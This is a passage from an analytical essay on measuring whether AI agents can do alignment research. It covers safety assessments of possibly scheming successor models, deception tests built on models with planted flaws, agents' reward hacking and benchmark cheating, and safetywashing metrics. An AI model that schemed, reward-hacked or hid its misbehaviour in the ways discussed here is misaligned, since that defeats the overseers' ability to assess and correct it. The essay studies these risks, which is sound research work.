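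Carlsmith seems right that an experiment gives people more to work with than a bare argument. But the critic's point matters a lot for milestones, because a company can count more valid criticisms from its agents every month and still not know what share of serious faults they miss.

### A wrong safety assessment without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues make a more pessimistic argument in the paper that supplied the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. They imagine a developer that automates alignment research over several generations of AI:

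1. The developer starts with Agent 0 and establishes that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
2. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers on how to align a more capable successor, Agent 1.
3. The people and agents combine everything they have learned into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
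4. If the estimate shows low risk, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence.

The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. Of the models given a 99% chance of being safe, about 99% should be safe. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but a developer would have only a handful of assessments and might not find out which were right.

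Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the plan could fail even if the agents are not scheming, because the research could look convincing and the assessment could still be wrong. They set aside the case where a scheming agent sabotages the research. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, since the developer then at least knows that it has failed.

This can happen through mistakes in individual pieces of research. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. A person would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Agents also produce research much faster than people can read it, and some of their arguments may eventually use ideas that no reviewer can follow.

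The other way is to combine correct research badly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next agent is not scheming, but that all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. An honest model passes each paper's test 80% of the time, and a scheming model passes 40% of the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is scheming drops to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes as often as an honest one. After the same ten passes, the probability of scheming is about 17%, and passing tests from a thousand more papers based on the same theory would not lower it further.

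Science normally recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on this kind of recovery, because a developer may deploy a misaligned model before anyone discovers the mistake.

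They see two possible remedies, and neither is ready. A developer could train agents on a related task that is easier to grade and hope that the skill carries over, but measuring whether it does requires being able to grade the original task. Or people could use AI to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones. Some of the smaller judgements would still be difficult, and existing methods are not good at recombining uncertain answers that depend on one another.

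### Where the argument depends on its assumptions

Assuming that Agent 0 is not scheming makes the plan look safer than it is, so dropping that assumption would only strengthen the conclusion. The other assumptions are more open to dispute.

The argument's most important assumption is that errors will not come to light in time. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, and its failures are visible and repairable, developers can learn from them much as other engineers do. The argument fully applies only from the first generation of models that could both hide its misalignment and do irreversible harm. Nobody knows how many generations away that is, or whether developers would recognise it.

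A related assumption is that agents' mistakes will be harder to spot than people's. There are plausible reasons to expect this, but Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how many errors get past reviewers in research by either agents or people. There is also some evidence against it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's test showed that AI systems have become very good at finding ordinary errors in papers, and a company can have a hundred agents check a result that would otherwise get two human reviewers. These checks help much less if the checking agents have the same blind spots as the agent that did the work.

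If human judgement on these questions is noisy because experts make independent mistakes, a developer can reduce the noise by averaging more opinions. But averaging doesn't correct a bias that the experts share, such as physicists' belief in the aether, and it increases their confidence in the mistake. The argument holds only if experts share mistakes on the questions that decide the assessment. That seems likely for at least some of those questions, because the field is small and close-knit.

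A developer that took this problem seriously could allow for it. In the invented example, anyone who knew that the ten papers shared a doubtful theory would report 17% and not deploy the model. The plan would then fail, but the developer would know it had, which is much safer. So the argument does not show that automated alignment research must end in false confidence. But an assessor needs to know which assumptions the evidence shares, and there may be important ones that nobody has noticed.

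### METR's judgement tasks

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested agents on work that a computer can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also tested models' judgement in METR's November update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

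The design task is especially relevant to alignment because people designed the evaluations in both of Anthropic's experiments, and an agent that could design a good evaluation would take over that work.

METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The article also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

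These statements may describe different standards, so they could both be true. Suppose the researchers score each design from 1 to 5, where 3 means competent and 4 means good enough to build and use, and the bar is 3. A model whose designs all score 3 meets the bar, but none of its designs is good enough to use. On that reading, agents have gone from bad designs to acceptable ones in a year, but a METR researcher would still rather start from another idea. A company could truthfully quote either result, so whoever writes a milestone should specify exactly what the grader is agreeing to, for example "I would spend a week building this", which is much harder to misread than "above the bar".

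METR has noticed similar weaknesses in longer work. In June METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 had solved software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve, but that on a more open-ended research task the model made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. By September METR (2026) was helping to assess Claude Mythos 5.1 with Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) found a substantial improvement over Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

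These results suggest that judgement is improving but remains weaker than coding. They don't yet show how fast judgement is improving. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Scoring arguments about open questions

For the philosophical task, METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which METR (2026) also lists among its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea behind LMCA, which is that experts can often agree on whether a particular objection to, for example, utilitarianism is any good, even if they may never agree on whether utilitarianism is true.

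Each item in LMCA pairs a short text that defends a position with a critique of that text. The topics include AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rate the critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target, and how good it is overall. Rating a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes.

One of the texts is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds clever but is wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique is that the second premise brings in the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three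 experts gave the bad critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one scores between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 rated the strength of the bad critique at 0.9.

The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings, according to Epoch AI. A model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the critiques, and the researchers estimate from how closely these raters agreed that the highest achievable score is about 85.

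A correlation shows whether the model puts the critiques in roughly the right order and spacing, but not whether its ratings are too high or too low. If experts rate three critiques 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and a model rates them 0.4, 0.7 and 1, the correlation is perfect. But an agent that accepted every critique with a model rating of 0.4 or higher would accept the one that experts rated 0.

The experts' ratings also come largely from a few people who work together. In the 2025 version, Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the other raters together contributed 512 ratings. A high score on LMCA therefore means that a model judges arguments much as Cooper and a few colleagues do, but it doesn't show whether they judge well.

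A model might also score well by recognising who wrote a critique. The raters did not see the source, but Cooper and colleagues admit it was often obvious. Critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, and long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong, so a model could do fairly well by rewarding the researchers' style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that a model trained on the experts' ratings improved mostly at identifying low-quality critiques, many of them model-written. It still outperformed the untrained model when the critiques were rewritten, so style cannot explain the whole improvement.

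Cooper and colleagues found that scores on LMCA matched the models' general capabilities well, although extra reasoning did not usually help. But in the LessWrong forum post *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) calls current models' relative weakness at conceptual reasoning "almost orthogonal" to overall capability. Both could be partly right, because each new model may be better at judging arguments than the last but still worse at judging arguments than at writing code.

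### Agents that build benchmarks

METR's researchers graded evaluation designs by hand. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the grading as well. Their system, AutoBenchmark, comes mainly from Meta's AI research group. An agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 decides what a new benchmark should measure, then writes ten tasks, the grading criteria and a reference solution. Other models attempt the tasks, and the agent revises the benchmark ten times based on their results.

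The agent tries to make the tasks difficult, and it could cheat by making them impossible. So before any model attempts a task, the system checks that the agent's own reference solution scores at least 0.9. An AI judge then reviews the benchmark on five criteria, including whether it is correct, feasible and useful, and rejects versions that fail.

Li and colleagues varied how much direction people gave. In one benchmark, the models had to decide whether a scientific paper's authors had resolved a reviewer's objection. The table gives the models' average scores on the best accepted version. Lower scores mean a harder benchmark. The last two models took no part in the revisions.

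| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent also chose the topic) | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence on what to measure | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and chosen sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without guidance, the agent produced a benchmark that the models could already nearly solve. A one-sentence instruction made little difference to most of the models' scores, but detailed instructions roughly halved them. The first row comes from a single run on a different topic, so the comparison is rough. Detailed instructions helped less on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where they lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

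The AI judge found mistakes that would embarrass a human researcher. In one version, notes in the files given to the models revealed the answers. Another version used programming bugs so well known that the models had probably memorised the fixes. The agent had also cited a textbook chapter but saved the university's home page instead.

The judge caught these, which is encouraging, but it was Muse Spark 1.1, the same model that built the benchmarks and attempted the tasks. It can detect a leaked answer, but any mistake in its criteria for a worthwhile benchmark will affect both the benchmarks it builds and its judgements of them. METR's human graders are a better check on usefulness, although they can review far fewer designs.

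The difficulty score would also be hard to use as a milestone, because a better model may both write harder tasks and solve more of them. The score could then stay flat while both abilities improved. Using the same models as solvers every year would fix this until they became too weak by comparison to be useful.

None of these benchmarks concerned alignment, but a tester could adapt the method. An agent could design a test for deception, and the tester could run it on models with planted flaws, such as those in *AuditBench*, and on clean copies. A good test would distinguish the two groups, so a score could replace part of the expert's judgement, at least for kinds of deception that people already know how to plant.

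### Blind grading

A company could turn expert opinion into an indicator by mixing agents' research proposals with human ones and asking experts to grade them all without knowing which are which. This prevents graders from being harsh on agents because they dislike AI, or generous because they expected worse.

Blinding fails if the graders can recognise the author, as they often could with LMCA. The company can check by asking them to guess whether a human or an agent wrote each proposal. With 20 human and 20 agent proposals, random guessing gets about 20 right. If the graders get 32 right, the blinding failed. Having an editor put every proposal into one style, as in the proposed trial with safety researchers, might fix muddled thinking as well as the prose.

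The result depends just as much on which human work the agents' proposals are compared with. Agents might beat the average internal proposal but lose badly to the ideas that a team's best researcher would pursue. The company should also say how many proposals the agents wrote and who chose among them, because if a person picked the best 20 out of 1,000, the test partly measures that person's taste.

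A philosophy competition run by Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell will have a similar difficulty. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) says the competition aims to gauge AI's philosophical ability "in a way transparent to the philosophical community". Autonomous agents may enter if a named person acts as custodian. A brilliant winning essay would show that AI can write one, but not that it can produce good work reliably, as an automated researcher must.

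Small trials give imprecise results. Suppose graders compare 50 pairs of proposals, each with one written by a human and one by an agent, and prefer the agent's in half of them. The margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes about 385 pairs. If two experts spend an hour each on every pair, at $150 an hour, the grading costs about $115,000. A large AI company could easily pay this, but finding 770 hours of expert time in a small field would be harder.

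### Agreement between graders

If experts cannot agree on which proposals are good, their average grade means little. But graders can agree often just by chance. Suppose two graders each approve 90% of proposals. Even if they decide at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 85%, that is only a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this fraction (about 0.17) Cohen's kappa.

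How much experts agree also depends on what they are asked to rate. Four LMCA experts rated the same critique of approval voting, in which people can vote for several candidates. Their ratings of its strength ranged from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings ranged only from 0.27 to 0.35. They apparently agreed on how good the critique was but divided the credit differently between strength and centrality. A milestone based on the strength rating would be needlessly noisy.

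Discussion usually brings graders' ratings closer together. This can be because one grader has spotted something the other missed, or because one is more senior. Cooper and colleagues let experts revise their ratings after a discussion but kept the originals. A company should do the same and report how closely the original ratings agreed.

High agreement among graders doesn't rule out a shared mistake. Graders who work at the same company, read the same papers and share an office may well agree for the wrong reasons. Adding graders who reject the company's approach to alignment would lower the agreement, but the agreement that remained would be better evidence that the grades are right.

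### Planted errors

A company can test the graders by inserting known errors into some of the work they review. It can also use the results to estimate how many real errors they missed. Suppose graders find 16 of 20 planted errors, or 80%, along with 40 real ones. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, the work contained about 50 real errors and they missed about 10.

The estimate holds only if graders catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones. People plant mistakes that they know how to recognise, and these are probably easier to find. If the 40 real errors the graders found are only 40% of the total, there were 100 and they missed 60, even though their result on planted errors would look just as good.

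Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version, in which one team has an agent hide errors throughout a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with help from other agents. The errors should be less obvious because the first team is trying to win. The team should also plant omissions, since the critic of Carlsmith's essay was most worried about the missing idea that nobody notices. For example, a tester could remove the strongest objection from a safety argument, tidy up the text, and see whether a reviewer raises it. The test can't cover mistakes that the whole field still believes to be true, because nobody would know to plant them.

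Agents that do research will also need to pass such tests when they act as reviewers. Li and colleagues built a separate test, HackBench, partly to see whether agents could locate reward hacking, and found that current agents don't locate it well enough.

### Checking whether praised work held up

The graders' opinions are in effect predictions about whether the work will hold up, so a company can check them a year later. By then, other researchers may have repeated the experiment, used the method on a new model or found a fatal objection.

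Suppose graders praise 30 of 100 proposals, the company carries them out, and 21 hold up. The company can't tell from this 70% success rate whether the praised proposals were better than the 70 it dropped. It could find out by also carrying out ten of the rejected proposals, chosen at random. If seven of those hold up too, the graders' choices didn't improve the success rate.

Several generations of AI models are also released in a year, so the agent being evaluated will be obsolete by the time we know whether its ideas have survived. An idea's survival can be a poor sign that it is true, because a popular but mistaken idea may be repeated for years while a correct one goes unread.

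Bowkis and colleagues suggest a quicker method, using research that people have already completed but that is too recent for the model to have learned about. A tester gives an agent the notes, code and meeting records up to some point in a project, asks it to continue, and compares its work with that of people given the same material. The tester should not judge the agent by whether it did what the original team did, since the team may have made a poor choice.

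The tester could also ask the agent to predict how finished experiments turned out. This takes little work and produces a score, but the score needs a baseline. If 80% of published experiments confirmed what the researchers expected, an agent that always predicts success will be right 80% of the time. The tester should include failed and unpublished experiments, which companies have in large numbers and rarely release. Bowkis and colleagues point out a more basic limit when they discuss training agents on such predictions. An agent could correctly predict the result of every honesty test without knowing whether the tests measure honesty.

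## Separating progress in alignment research from general capability

A stronger model can raise every score described so far, even if capabilities research benefits from it far more than alignment research does. Researchers have a statistical test for this problem, but they designed it for safety benchmarks, not research agents. METR used one of the existing broad measures of general capability in estimating how much faster Anthropic now improves its models. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for alignment research.

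### The correlation test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. By "safetywashing" they mean presenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
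2. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the benchmarks on which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's value on this sum is its capability score.
4. Rank the models by capability score and again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

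This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that the math sections of the SAT and ACT, the two main American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.82. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger models) | 0.89 |
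| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests in disguise | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
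| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they studied largely tracked capability, and that they could not reliably guess which ones did. For example, ETHICS tests whether a model knows moral norms, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves, though both sound like tests of morality.

These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, and developers have changed their training a lot since then, so the individual correlations may well be out of date. The negative correlations still suggest a useful way to choose a milestone. If more capable models tend to be more sycophantic, a company that releases a more capable and less sycophantic model has probably done something to reduce sycophancy. A similar gain on TruthfulQA might require only a larger model.

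### What a correlation of 0.95 leaves over

Squaring an ordinary correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.95 squared is 0.9025, so capability leaves about 10% of the variance in the safety score unexplained.

Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across models and a correlation of 0.95 with capability. After accounting for capability, the remaining standard deviation is 10 × √(1 − 0.95²), or about 3.1 points. A company releases a model that is one standard deviation more capable than its predecessor and scores 12 points higher on safety. Capability alone predicts a rise of 9.5 points. The other 2.5 points are well within the normal scatter, so the company has no good evidence of progress on safety.

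The Brier score is a real case of this kind. It measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth, and researchers use it to test calibration. But a model can also improve its Brier score by getting more questions right, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy across chat models. A different measure, which compares only the stated confidence with the actual success rate, had a correlation of 0.20. (Their main correlations compare rankings, so squaring those gives the share of variance in the ranks rather than in the scores.)

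The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model. In the experiment on ten alignment failures, the agents similarly started from a fixed small model, so a rise in headroom closed could not come from a more capable small model, though it could still come from a more capable agent.

A high correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't prove that capability caused the safety gain, because developers may have improved their safety training while also building larger models. Random scores would have a correlation of about zero with capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures safety.

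### Running the test on research agents

To adapt the method, a tester could give the same alignment research task to agents based on many models and correlate their results with the models' general capability. The main weak-to-strong run cost about $18,000, so repeating it with 26 models would cost around $470,000 at the same price per run.

Using fewer models would save money but might leave the result inconclusive. With ten models and an observed correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be low by Ren and colleagues' standard or almost perfect. With 26 models, the interval is 0.60 to 0.91, which at least rules out a low correlation.

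Even if scores on the alignment task correlated very highly with general capability, the remaining differences would still give some useful information. If agents based on recent models did better on the task than older agents of equal general capability, something other than general capability must have improved. It might be the scaffold, the tools or training on similar tasks, and the tester would have to find out which.

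### Time horizons

The best-known measure of general capability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a person and still be completed by a model at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length.

Suppose a model completes 90% of 15-minute tasks, 75% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is four hours, but on the curve through these points its 80% time horizon is only about 42 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean someone can leave the model alone for four hours and expect a finished job.

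According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR previously estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, which is a little over threefold growth per year. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth per year, for the plot that preceded METR's November update, and reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. For the update, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original set. People's times on the longest tasks are estimates. In the update's title, METR warns that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Models remain weaker on METR's judgement tasks than at coding.

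The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whether a model reaches a milestone of "a 40-hour horizon" could therefore depend on whom METR hired to do the tasks.

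The same proportional increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

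Horizons also seem to be much longer on benchmarks than on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. For the same models at an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam puts the projected horizon of the best models on 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

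Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. Naam responds to this objection and others in an addendum. Even if the objection explains much of the gap, a company should not use METR's plot to estimate how much of its own research can be done by agents.

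### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is informative only for a short time, because models too weak for it all score near 0% and models too strong for it all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, deal with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and chooses the values that best fit this curve:

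expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Suppose model A does moderately well on an easy benchmark and gets nothing right on a hard one, while model C gets everything right on the easy one and half of the hard one. Neither benchmark alone shows how far apart A and C are. If a third model, B, gets some but not all of the questions right on both, its scores link the two benchmarks, so A and C can be placed on the same scale.

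The index covers a wider range of abilities than a time horizon, but only abilities that benchmarks test. Epoch AI found that progress on several capability measures clearly accelerated from about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024, but cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Much of alignment research consists of such tasks.

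### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main published evidence is a comparison of how fast Anthropic's models improved on the company's own version of the Epoch index between March 2024 and October 2025 and how fast they have improved since. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

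| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement on well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

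There is also some doubt about whether growth has sped up or jumped once. On LessWrong, dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at the larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and found that this fitted quite well. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) accepts that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump, but argues that the unreleased models METR included rule it out. The distinction matters for forecasting because a jump caused by one larger kind of model would not keep speeding up progress.

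METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It is more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On a simple reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.72. AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

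Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because the redactions covered METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The full case may therefore be stronger than the published one, but it isn't conclusive.

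### A threshold at a factor of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI causing "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the company has discussed as a twofold speed-up. The policy applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. This is a real milestone, unlike most figures in this field, because Anthropic set the level in advance and reaching it has consequences under the policy.

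Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below two, but the private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

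METR seems right about this. Both phrases accurately describe 1.97, but a reader would take "less than two" to mean that the threshold was still some way off. In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the November assessment. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that it "looks like" Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

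On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy an expected speed-up is enough, so the company didn't have to determine whether the current speed-up was 1.9 or 2.1, which no available method could have done given a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

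A rule that treats a capability as reached once a company expects to have it soon gives earlier warning, which is valuable for a safety threshold. It would be a poor rule for announcing an achievement, because a company could say it had built an automated alignment researcher before it had one and would have little reason to wait for evidence.

All these estimates concern how fast Anthropic makes its models more capable. They would be the same whether the company's alignment research had also doubled in speed or had not sped up at all. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have helped somewhat, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

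### Is it a problem if alignment scores follow capability?

If the goal is to predict when agents will be able to do alignment research, it is not a problem that a score tracks general capability, because an alignment researcher needs it anyway. If agents' scores on alignment research correlated with the Epoch index at 0.95, the index would be an easy way to forecast them. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that if a safety property reliably improves as models become more capable, safety researchers can leave it alone and work on problems that will remain.

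This is a good reason to use capability to forecast what agents will be able to do, but it doesn't show that alignment research will keep up with the models it is supposed to make safe. Chen and colleagues, whose agents repaired the ten measured failures, warn that alignment research may lag because its feedback is slower and the failures it deals with are rarer. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest that safety may be harder to accelerate than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if AI systems try to hide their misbehaviour.

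The cost of rare failures is easy to calculate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a failure rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about this many tests before the change and the same number after it:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If a model gets 40% of mathematics questions wrong and a new training method halves this to 20%, about 80 questions are enough to detect the improvement. If a model deceives a user in one conversation in 10,000 and a new method halves that rate, detecting the improvement takes about 470,000 conversations, and something has to judge each one for deception. An agent that can try a new idea every half hour gains little from its speed if each idea takes days to test.

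Researchers can get faster feedback on rare failures by designing situations that make them common, as most benchmarks do, but the benchmark is then only a proxy for behaviour in ordinary use. So the argument for a lag seems strongest for failures that are both rare and hard to provoke. There is much less reason to expect a lag for jailbreaks, because a tester can produce thousands of failures in an afternoon.

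### Measuring the lag

Testers could check for a lag by building two sets of tasks, one from alignment research and one from capabilities research, that take humans the same range of times to complete. They would then track a separate time horizon for each set.

Suppose agents start with a 50% time horizon of 16 hours on the capabilities tasks and 8 hours on the alignment tasks. If both horizons double every four months, alignment stays four months behind. If the alignment horizon instead doubles every six months, then after a year the horizons are 128 hours for capabilities and 32 hours for alignment. Agents reached 32 hours on the capabilities tasks eight months earlier, so the lag has doubled. A constant lag would suggest that gains in general capability are also driving progress in alignment research, while a growing lag would support the warning from Chen and colleagues.

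The choice of tasks could easily hide the lag. Tasks with automatic scoring are the easiest to include, but they are also the ones on which alignment research most resembles other machine learning. The test would therefore need some alignment tasks that experts grade, even though the grades would be noisier and the tasks would take longer to run.

A company could measure slow feedback more directly by recording the time from discovering a new kind of misbehaviour to confirming a repair on a held-out test, and dividing it by the time between model releases. If repairs take four months and a new model comes out every two, the ratio is 2, and two newer models have replaced the repaired one by the time the repair is confirmed. If releases speed up to one a month while repair time stays the same, the ratio rises to 4. Good automated alignment researchers should lower this ratio. The company would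 have to define "confirmed" in advance, since it could otherwise improve the figure by declaring repairs finished too early.

### The ratio of alignment uplift to capability uplift

The most direct comparison is between alignment and capabilities researchers at the same company. If AI makes the alignment researchers 1.5 times as productive and the capabilities researchers 2.5 times as productive, the ratio is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that AI helps both groups equally.

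Suppose a company has 20 alignment researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, each of whom would do one unit of work a year without AI.

| | Without AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment uplift | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Capability uplift | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Ratio | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Alignment work | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Capabilities work | 100 | 250 | 400 |
| Alignment work per 100 units of capabilities work | 20 | 12 | 10 |
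| Alignment staff needed to restore the original balance | 20 | 33 | 40 |

The company could truthfully announce that AI had doubled its alignment team's output, even though the amount of alignment work per unit of capabilities work had halved. It would have to double the size of the alignment team to restore the original balance. The ratio shows only the direction in which AI is shifting that balance, and the original balance may not have been the right one.

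Some errors cancel in a ratio. If everyone at the company overstates their uplift by half, both figures are wrong but the ratio is correct. The two groups may not exaggerate equally, though, since alignment researchers might be more sceptical of AI. If capabilities researchers overstate their uplift by a factor of 1.5 and alignment researchers by only 1.2, the true uplifts in the first year are 1.67 for capabilities and 1.25 for alignment, and the true ratio is 0.75 instead of 0.6.

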